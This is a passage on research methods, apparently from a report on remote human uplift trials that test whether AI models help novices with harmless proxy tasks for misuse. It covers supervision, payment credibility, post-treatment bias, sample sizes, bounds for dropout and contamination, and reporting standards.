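Comprehension questions show whether participants understand the rules. In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, 83.2% of the online participants who reached the questions solved them, and made about as many wrong attempts as laboratory participants. The clock team should ask these questions before random assignment, so that removing people who fail cannot unbalance the arms. But the questions don't measure belief, because a participant can correctly answer that the bonus is $40 and still expect never to receive it.

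### Training, assignment and the model

Participants who don't know how to use a chatbot will make it look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues trained all participants before assigning them to arms, with exercises on prompting, images, documents and false answers but no examples from the study. Even so, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, and some barely used the models at all. Four hours of training would double the clock trial's wage bill. It would also teach the control arm to use a tool that the team then forbids.

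Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying participants' training where possible. The clock team could give half the treatment arm an extra lesson after assignment, but with 30 people in each half, the trial would detect only a large difference. No affordable course can reproduce a determined attacker's months of practice.

Participants who learn their arm early may quit and try to re-enter in the other one. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an experiment on AI help with negotiation, hid the assignment until the task page loaded and kept returning participants in the same arm. It also excluded people who left mid-session and rejoined. Keeping them in the main analysis would be safer in an uplift trial, because whether people leave may depend on their arm.

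Kelly and colleagues recommend giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm, and offering the control arm AI access after the study. This offer might reduce resentment in that arm. A misuse trial can't offer participants a model without safety filters afterward, but it could offer an ordinary AI subscription.

The model can also change during the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees began to see more refusals from what was supposedly the same model and could no longer get the earlier version. A team can ask the provider to guarantee a fixed version, then give participants access to it through the study's own website. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the result becomes outdated as newer models come out. Hong and colleagues instead added new models when companies released them, on days 28 and 35 of 39, so their result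 applies to a changing set of tools.

### Showing that partners exist

If the task involves a partner, participants need evidence that the partner is real, and it should be hard for the researchers to fake. Eckel and Wilson kept a telephone line open between two laboratories, but nearly four in ten first players still had doubts. A remote team could put each pair on a one-minute video call and let each person ask the other to do something unscripted, such as hold up a particular household object. AI-generated video will make these calls less convincing over time. The calls also reveal age, sex and ethnicity, which may affect how partners treat each other.

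Alternatively, twenty participants could join a group call before the software pairs them anonymously for a typed conversation. They would see that enough real people were present, but would still have to trust that the messages came from one of them.

Live partners also have to be available at the same time. Arechar and colleagues told participants in the recruitment notice that groups consisted of real people. Their waiting page showed how many more players a group needed and how long participants had to wait before they could leave with their fee. Under this procedure, 89% of participants who passed the comprehension questions joined a group. When someone dropped out, the researchers told the others and let them continue as a smaller group. Replacing dropouts with computer-generated decisions would have given everyone a reason to doubt their partners.

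Even so, 18% of players dropped out, and only 53% of the groups of four finished intact. Each complete group cost $49.25, compared with $80.08 in the laboratory, where participants earned about three times as much. Most of the saving came from lower pay, so a remote trial that paid laboratory rates could easily cost more per complete group.

### Paying for progress

A larger bonus needs a stronger guarantee than a $4 payment. The team can place it in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done. Participants then know the money exists, but they may still doubt that the researchers will grade them fairly. Independent graders and criteria published in advance address that doubt. Paying part of the bonus at the start is even more convincing, but participants who keep the advance regardless of their work have no financial reason to earn that part. If the clock team advanced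 everyone $20 and 10% left with the money, it would lose $240.

The rule for earning the bonus can create a difference between the arms. Suppose everyone who reaches a fixed score earns $100, and 20% of the control arm and 50% of the treatment arm can reach it. The bonus is then worth an average of $20 to control participants and $50 to treatment participants, so the control arm has less reason to take part and a strong reason to cheat by secretly using AI. Paying $40 to the top half of each arm makes the average $20 in both, but control participants can still get ahead by cheating.

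Paying for recorded progress avoids this problem. The clock team could pay $5 for each half-hourly record of the kind Zhang and colleagues collected, with a note of what the participant had checked since the last one. Everyone could earn $40 over four hours. Using a forbidden chatbot wouldn't increase that sum, though it could still save effort. Some people will pad their notes, so a grader who doesn't know which trial arm they were in should check a sample. Anyone who finishes early with an adequate plan should receive the remaining payments, or the scheme will reward slow work.

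Participants also need someone to contact. Kelly and colleagues suggest a named person who replies within a set period, such as 24 to 48 hours. That is too slow for a four-hour task, because a participant with an unanswered question about payment may leave.

### Supervision at home

Forbidden AI use is the hardest problem to solve remotely, because participants can reach for a phone that the researchers don't control.

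| Measure | What it deters or reveals | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder and pledge | Casual AI use | Determined cheating | Almost nothing |
| Blocking copy and paste | Moving text to and from a chatbot | Screenshots, phones, some AI agents | Awkward writing and note-taking |
| Activity logs | Pasting, long absences, idle time | Retyped answers | False alarms |
| Screen recording | Chatbot use on that computer | Phones and other computers | Privacy, hours of footage |
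| Loaned laptop with AI sites blocked | Chatbot use on that computer | Phones and other computers | Equipment and postage |
| Live video supervision | Visible use of a second device | Anything out of view | Staff time, discomfort |

Simply asking participants not to use AI may reduce how often they do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* asked 50 people on Prolific to agree to complete a survey without AI. Suspected use was 0%, compared with 8% in the ordinary survey, but the difference was not statistically significant. WULab cites Prolific's own estimate that reminders can cut AI-assisted answers by more than 60%.

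Blocks on copying and pasting can still allow for legitimate writing. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* disabled copying, pasting, dragging and right-click menus on task pages, but allowed pasting into written answers and recorded the location and length of each paste. However, Rilla and colleagues found that some browser plugins imitate human actions and don't register as copying or pasting.

Automatic penalties can damage participants' trust. The software in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* removed a handful of people who had made a good effort. The researchers reviewed every complaint and paid these people, but a participant who already doubts they will be paid may see sudden removal as confirmation. It is better to let flagged participants finish, pay them, and have someone who doesn't know which trial arm they are in review the evidence.

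Loaned laptops give researchers the most control over the computer. A remote team can't block AI on the network itself, as Hong and colleagues could, but it can route the laptop's traffic through its own filter. If the clock team ran four batches of 30 people, it could reuse 30 laptops costing $250 each. With $40 per person for postage, the total would be $12,300, more than the participants' wages. Both arms need the same laptops because a difference in equipment may affect the result.

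For a short task, live supervision may be cheaper. One person watching eight participants by video could cover the clock trial in 60 staff hours. Rilla and colleagues describe a stricter version in which participants answer aloud and the researcher records what they say. That version suits short factual questions better than long written plans.

### Privacy and the effect of being watched

Screen recordings can capture private messages and bank details, and in a misuse trial they can link a named person to searches about a dangerous subject. A loaned laptop contains nothing personal, and sending its traffic through the study's connection keeps those searches off the participant's home internet account. WULab advises recording only typing patterns, such as whether text was typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. Researchers should store names separately from task records, as Hong and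 colleagues did by giving participants code names, and tell participants when the recordings will be deleted.

Participants who know they are being watched may avoid asking a model blunt questions, or give up after one refusal for fear of looking suspicious. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without AI and 50% with it, but being watched lowers the rate to 30% for a third of the treatment arm. The measured uplift then falls from 30 points to about 23. Cheating at the rate in the Argentine trial would reduce it only to 26, so intrusive supervision could distort the result more than the cheating it prevents.

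Researchers can reduce this fear by stating in writing that the participant has permission to research the task and that reviewers will use the recordings only to check compliance. Logging only the names of programs and websites, not the contents of the screen, is less intrusive and still reveals most chatbot use on that computer. Even if researchers record both arms in the same way, the recording may affect them differently, because only the treatment arm has a model to question.

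### Amnesty and debriefing

After the study, researchers can send participants a form asking whether they broke the rules, and promise not to penalise those who did. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended such an amnesty. The promise is most credible once the full payment has arrived, but participants then have little reason to reply. The clock team could offer another $2 for completing the form, whatever the answers. It should ask both arms which tools they used, for which parts of the task and for how long, because people in the treatment arm may have used a chatbot other than the one supplied.

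The share of participants who admit to cheating is only a minimum, since some people will lie or forget. Excluding everyone who confesses would unbalance the arms, so the answers are more useful for a secondary analysis. In the debriefing, researchers should explain anything they withheld, tell participants how to withdraw their data, and offer support to anyone the subject has upset.

### Why the danger can't be made to feel real

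Misuse trials need harmless proxy tasks, and the choice of task limits what the results can show. Scale AI, whose researchers led Zhang and colleagues' trial, kept it entirely digital to limit potential harm. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Their threshold is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on those tasks. Researchers can run this test only on safe tasks, so they must still assume that the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous one.

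Researchers can ethically create some pressure with deadlines, bonuses and the possible loss of money the study provided. They can also use role-play, as Amazon's researchers did, if participants know it is fiction. Even then, crowdworkers in studies of high-stakes choices can be motivated mainly by payment rather than the apparent importance of the decision, as Kaur and colleagues note.

Researchers could cause lasting distress, or lead someone to call the police, if they falsely told participants that the danger was real, for example that their plan could hurt someone or that the police might investigate them. Participants would also have consented to a different experience from the one they got, and explaining the truth afterwards cannot undo hours of fear.

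The lie would also distort the measurement. Suppose that of 100 law-abiding recruits, 60 believe the danger is real and refuse to continue, 30 don't believe it and carry on, and 10 believe it and carry on. Three-quarters of the remaining participants then feel no more danger than they would in an honest trial, and the rest are unusual in their willingness to continue. Participants in the treatment arm could also ask the model whether the story was plausible, so the deception might fail more often in one arm than in the other.

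Participants who realise the cover story is false have good reason to doubt the promises about partners and payment too. Collins (2026) notes in *The AI behind the curtain* that people who suspect deception change their behaviour, which undermines the experiment.

### What to do first

Few teams have the resources for every measure. Every trial requires informed consent, honest instructions and a harmless task, so the table ranks only the other measures.

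| Priority | Solo knowledge task | Persuasion task with a human target | Multi-day technical project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live supervision or a locked laptop | Live proof that partners are real | Prompt payment for each stage |
| 2 | Equal pay for progress in both arms | Questions that check who might lie | Same-day support and dropout monitoring |
| 3 | A small paid task first | Supervision of the people writing messages | Locked laptops and fixed daily sessions |
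| 4 | Training in AI use | Bonuses funded entirely by the study | AI training and a fixed model version |

In a solo knowledge task, keeping AI out of the control arm matters most, because a control participant who copies a chatbot's answer may score as well as the treatment arm. The task usually fits into one session, so it is practical to supervise participants throughout. Since they work alone, they don't need proof that partners are real.

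A persuasion trial fails if the people on either side think the exchange is staged. Researchers can truthfully promise not to lie to participants, while warning that other participants might. The warning preserves the ordinary suspicion a scam target would feel. Targets should risk only money the study has given them. Researchers should also supervise participants, because those in the control group could otherwise have a chatbot write their messages.

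Doubts about payment can grow over a multi-day project, and participants can leave at any stage. Kelly and colleagues recommend tracking dropout by arm during the trial and deciding in advance what level would trigger a review. Participants could also use their own chatbots in the evenings. Hong and colleagues banned study outside the scheduled sessions. A remote team could copy their fixed hours, but would rely mostly on participants' honesty for the rest of the day.

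Trials should not run remotely if their tasks need a laboratory, or if the materials or the model would be dangerous outside a supervised room. Hong and colleagues allowed access to models without safety classifiers only in supervised sessions. Giving strangers access to such models at home could provide the help that the trial is meant to assess.

A remote trial is also a poor choice when the decision depends on whether anyone can succeed without AI, because one undetected cheat could change the answer. It is a poor choice, too, when a null result would justify an irreversible release. In a METR (2026) post on the lessons of Hong and colleagues' trial, one of its researchers argues that trials can sometimes follow a model's release because the company can still tighten its safeguards, but that argument doesn't hold for a release the company can't withdraw.

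On-site work is expensive, but a shorter trial could cost less than the eight-week one, which cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year. According to METR's post, the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, is a bigger obstacle than money.

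## Measuring the error that remains

Even in a carefully run remote trial, some participants will doubt the payment, lose interest or use a forbidden chatbot. The team then has to estimate whether these participants raised or lowered the measured uplift, and by how much.

### Why dropping the doubters backfires

The estimate can get worse if researchers analyse only the participants who say afterwards that they believed they would be paid, or that their partner was real, because having the AI can itself change what people believe. For example, a polished chatbot may make the study look well funded, while people in the control arm see only a plain web page.

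Suppose each arm has 50 careful people and 50 casual ones. For simplicity, belief doesn't affect anyone's performance, and the model raises everyone's chance of success by 30 percentage points.

| Participants | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (50 per arm) | 30% | 60% |
| Casual (50 per arm) | 10% | 40% |
| Whole arm | 20% | 50% |

Careful people all believe they will be paid, but casual people believe it only if they have the chatbot. Excluding participants who doubt the payment removes the 50 casual people from the control arm and nobody from the treatment arm, so the comparison becomes 30% against 50%, an uplift of 20 points instead of 30. If the chatbot instead made casual people doubt the payment, and those without it believed they would be paid, the comparison would be 20% against 60%, an uplift of 40 points.

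Excluding doubters can bias the estimate even when both arms lose the same number of people. If 20 casual people doubt in the control arm and 20 careful people doubt in the treatment arm, the remaining 80 in each arm succeed 22.5% of the time in control and 47.5% in treatment, and the estimate is 25 points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the general rule that comparing people across arms who share a value measured after treatment has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that value unchanged. For instance, a drug that keeps weak patients alive can make its survivors look sicker than the survivors in the control group.

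The mistake is common. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, checked 75 articles reporting experiments in leading political science journals. In 35 of them, researchers had dropped people or adjusted results using something the treatment could have affected. Montgomery and colleagues warn against excluding people for suspicion about a study's purpose, among other grounds.

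They also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk to show how large the error can be. Telling people that Donald Trump had named a judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. Among people who afterwards rated the judge's politics as close to their own, the same information seemed to raise support by 0.26. The information had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge were more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group.

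Answers collected after an uplift task may also depend on how the task went. Someone who has just failed may say they never expected the bonus anyway, and dropping that person removes a failure from the data. Researchers can still ask after the task, provided they treat the answers as an outcome and keep everyone in the analysis. Hergueux and Jacquemet did this in Paris when they compared average confidence in the laboratory and online groups.

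### Asking first and counting everyone

If a team asks participants before assignment whether they believe what they've been told about partners, payment and stakes, AI access can't affect their answers. The team can then compare uplift among believers with uplift among doubters, since assignment is still random within each group. A difference wouldn't show that belief itself changes uplift, however, because doubters may differ from believers in other ways, such as how seriously they take the task.

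Asking early can also create the doubt. Participants who had never wondered about payment may start to when they read, "How confident are you that we will pay you?" *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off and a design that addresses it, in which researchers randomly assign participants to answer the question before or after treatment. If the overall uplift is 30 points among people asked before treatment and 22 among those asked after, the question probably changed behaviour. Of the studies the paper reviews, two found little sign of such effects in political science experiments, while another found that some lasted for weeks. The clock team could put the question among several others in its paid recruitment task, days before the trial.

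Researchers should always report the intention-to-treat result, which counts everyone they assigned to a group. Kelly and colleagues make this their main analysis and treat any estimate for people who followed the rules as a secondary check.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show how to estimate the effect among people who engage with a treatment by dividing the difference between arms across all participants by the share of the treatment arm who engaged. This works in the earlier example, where 40% of each arm gave up and always failed. The 18-point difference divided by 0.6 gives the true effect of 30 points.

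The method assumes that the treatment has no average effect on people who don't engage. That is plausible for a survey, since a text can hardly influence someone who doesn't read it, but people who have stopped trying in an uplift trial can still raise their scores by pasting the question into the chatbot. When pasting worked 45% of the time, the observed difference was 36 points, and dividing by 0.6 would give 60, twice the true figure. Researchers should therefore use this correction only for tasks on which the AI alone scores about the same as someone who gives up without AI.

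They also need to know how many people engaged, and any single check will misclassify some of them. Nakamura and Imai prove that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate this number if their errors are independent, because researchers can then infer how often each check is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them. In a media literacy experiment they reanalysed, about 82% of people passed each of three comprehension questions but only 66% passed all three. They estimated that more than 66% had taken in the material. An uplift trial could combine a comprehension question, a log of idle time and a blind grader's rating of the participant's notes.

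### Randomising how credible the study is

Researchers can measure how doubt affects uplift by varying the amount of doubt at random, a method called randomised credibility. Half of each arm gets an ordinary written promise of payment, and the other half also sees that a third party already holds the money. Both halves earn the same amounts, and everything the researchers tell them is true. If the task involves partners, half of the pairs could have a short video call first, while the rest only read that their partner is a real person.

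In a hypothetical trial, 60% of people given the ordinary promise of payment believe it, and the uplift across that whole group is 24 points. With the stronger proof, 90% believe they will be paid and the uplift is 30 points. Raising belief by 30 percentage points therefore raised uplift by 6 points. If convincing the remaining 10% had a proportional effect, the uplift would be 32 points.

This calculation assumes that the proof works only by changing belief. But seeing money set aside may also make people feel obliged to work, and a video call may make partners like each other more. If uplift doesn't change, researchers should check whether belief did, because an experiment in which belief stayed at 60% can't show how doubt affects uplift.

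### Randomising the setting

Randomised credibility isolates one cause. To measure the combined effect of working at home, including doubt, distraction and forbidden AI use, researchers can randomise both AI access and setting. This two-by-two design has four groups, or cells. The setting effect is the difference between the two uplifts:

setting effect = (remote treatment − remote control) − (on-site treatment − on-site control)

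The rates below come from the example in which 40% of participants gave up and failed, with the disengagement now occurring only at home.

| Setting | Control | Treatment | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 12% | 30% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| On site | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |

The setting effect is 18 − 30 = −12 points, so the remote trial understates uplift by 12 points relative to the on-site trial. There is no setting effect when uplift is measured as a ratio.

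Hergueux and Jacquemet's Paris experiment is a model for the half of this design that concerns setting. Their laboratory had only 20 places per session, so they turned away any extra arrivals, while the online session admitted everybody. An uplift trial should record who is turned away and who doesn't travel to the site, because these people may differ from those who log in at home. Everyone recruited must also live within reach of the laboratory, so the result applies to local volunteers and not necessarily to anonymous crowdworkers elsewhere.

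### How many people it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap at the 5% significance level, each cell needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.12² ≈ 395

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Each product in the second bracket is a cell's success rate times its failure rate, which measures how much chance variation that cell adds. Four cells of 395 people make a total of about 1,600. At the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety research, the total rises to about 2,600.

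Detecting the 30-point uplift on site would take only about 36 people per arm. The setting effect is much harder to detect because it is smaller and because all four cells contribute chance variation. Kelly and colleagues give a rule of thumb that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself, when the difference is as large as the effect. Here the uplift is two and a half times the setting effect, which multiplies the required sample by a further factor of about six.

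The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants. Split into four groups, a trial of that size could reliably detect a setting effect only if it were about 45 points or more, which is larger than either uplift in the example. Half of the 1,600 participants would also have to work on site. At the eight-week biology trial's cost per person, those 800 places would cost nearly $10 million, although a four-hour task would cost far less.

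### Cheaper designs

Adding remote participants can make up for a smaller on-site group only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the chance variation on site. Even with unlimited remote participants, detecting the 12-point gap would take about 224 people in each on-site arm. With 300 in each on-site arm, a team would need about 675 in each remote arm. That is nearly 200 fewer on-site participants in total, but about 560 more remote ones.

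At best, an on-site group of 50 per arm could detect a setting effect of about 25 points or more. It would still be a useful check for gross failure. If four-fifths of the remote control arm were secretly using AI, as the Mechanical Turk figures suggested they might be, the control success rate would rise from 20% to about 45%. Comparing 50 remote control participants with 50 on site would probably reveal that increase.

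Using scores instead of passes and failures also reduces the number of people needed. Suppose AI raises scores on the clock plans by 4 marks on site and 2.4 at home, and marks within every cell have a standard deviation of 4. Detecting the 1.6-mark setting effect would take about 196 people per cell, half as many as before. In the laboratory biology trial, Hong and colleagues analysed progress step by step and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. Progress through early steps is a weaker sign of danger than finishing, so a team should report both.

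Whether a setting effect appears can also depend on whether uplift is measured in scores or pass rates. If everyone at home loses two marks, with or without AI, the uplift in marks stays the same. But if 20% of participants on site pass without AI and 50% pass with it, the same loss would reduce those rates to about 9% and 31%, assuming a fixed pass mark and normally distributed marks with a standard deviation of 4. The uplift in pass rates would fall from 30 percentage points to 22.

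A within-person design reduces the number of participants needed the most. Each participant does one task with AI and a similar one without it, as the ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions did many times, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. If the two marks correlate at 0.5, the clock team needs about 98 people per setting, or 196 in total instead of 785. However, each person has to work twice as long, and may carry over what the chatbot taught them or resent losing it. Researchers should randomise the order of the tasks and which one each person does with AI. They should also keep each person in one setting, because someone who has met the team in a laboratory may trust the team more when working at home.

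### Bounds for dropout and contamination

Researchers can calculate the largest and smallest uplift consistent with the data without guessing how participants who dropped out would have done. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people start in each arm and 10 leave each one. Of those who stay, 45 succeed with AI and 18 without it. Counting everyone who left as a failure gives an uplift of 27 percentage points.

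The uplift is lowest if everyone who left the control arm would have succeeded and everyone who left the treatment arm would have failed, which gives 45 − 28, or 17 points. It is highest under the opposite assumption, which gives 55 − 18, or 37 points. The width of this range, 20 points, is the sum of the two dropout rates. A plausible assumption can narrow the range: if the people who left the control arm would have succeeded at most twice as often as those who stayed, the lower bound rises to 23 points.

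These bounds can be very wide when success is rare. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 9 people completed the core workflow, while 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Under the extreme assumptions about those 25, the difference between the arms could be anywhere from 17 percentage points against AI to 16 points in its favour. If none of them had more than a 20% chance of success, the range shrinks to between 4.5 points against AI and 2 points in its favour. Neither range includes chance variation, which researchers have to add.

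A team can treat contamination the same way. Suppose the success rate is 24% in the control arm and 50% in the AI arm. In the control arm, 5% of participants admit using a chatbot, and the team estimates from activity logs that at most 20% did. Dividing the 26-point difference by 1 − c, as described earlier, gives an uplift between 27 and 33 points if cheaters gain as much from AI as everyone else. Suppose instead that the team knows 10% cheated, but assumes only that AI didn't make them less likely to succeed. The uplift is then between 26 points, if the cheaters would have done as well without AI, and 36 points, if they all succeeded and would all have failed without it.

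A wide range may still be enough for a decision. A developer that would restrict a model at 20 points of uplift can act on a range of 26 to 36, because the whole range is above its limit. If the limit were 30 points, the developer would need a better trial, because the true uplift could be on either side of it.

### Participants who try to please

Participants may guess what result the researchers hope for and try to help produce it, which psychologists call experimenter demand. In an uplift trial, people without AI might stop early because they think they are supposed to do badly, and people with AI might use it more than they otherwise would. Participants can't answer a hard question correctly just by wanting to help, so demand probably affects effort more than ability.

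Researchers can ask all participants at the end what they thought the study was meant to show, and compare the answers between arms without excluding anyone. To measure how these beliefs affect uplift, they have to randomly vary the hints participants get about the expected result. They could do this without deceiving anyone by describing real trials, telling half of each arm about one in which AI helped novices a great deal and the other half about one in which it made no significant difference. If the uplift is 31 points after the encouraging example and 29 after the discouraging one, the weaker hints in ordinary instructions are unlikely to matter much. A small trial couldn't establish this, because the comparison again needs four groups.

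The examples would also change what people expect of the chatbot, and so how much they use it. Paskov and colleagues observe that researchers can treat such expectations either as an error to remove or as part of how people really use AI. The second view has some merit for a misuse trial, since attackers have expectations too, but it doesn't extend to participants' wish to please the researchers, which attackers don't share.

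### What to disclose

Readers can't calculate any of these bounds from a ratio alone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that model cards often omit even whether participants had a day or a week. Kelly and colleagues note that STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological model evaluations, excludes trials with people. Their own guidelines call for many of the items below, but remote trials also need the added questions about belief, payment and partners.

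| What to report | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Where each arm worked, for how long, and who supervised | Whether the setting could matter |
| Pay, bonus rules, payment date and any proof given | Reasons to doubt, coast or cheat |
| Belief in payment and partners, by arm, with the wording and timing of the questions | How common doubt was, and whether AI access changed it |
| Numbers assigned, started, finished and excluded, by arm, with reasons | Bounds for dropout |
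| Admitted and detected AI use in the control arm | Bounds for contamination |
| Active time, idle time and number of model queries | Differences in effort |
| Success counts or average scores for everyone assigned | The difference, ratio and odds ratio |
| The AI-alone score | What someone could achieve by copying |
| Funding and free model access from AI companies | Conflicts of interest |

Almost none of this would help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to omit it. The tasks and the participants' answers are more sensitive, and for these Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which vetted reviewers see more than the public.

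Researchers should also commit in advance to the measure of uplift, the grounds for exclusion and the assumptions behind any bounds, because each of these choices can change the conclusion. A public plan might reveal dangerous methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep these plans in restricted archives and arrange an independent review of the methods before data collection begins.
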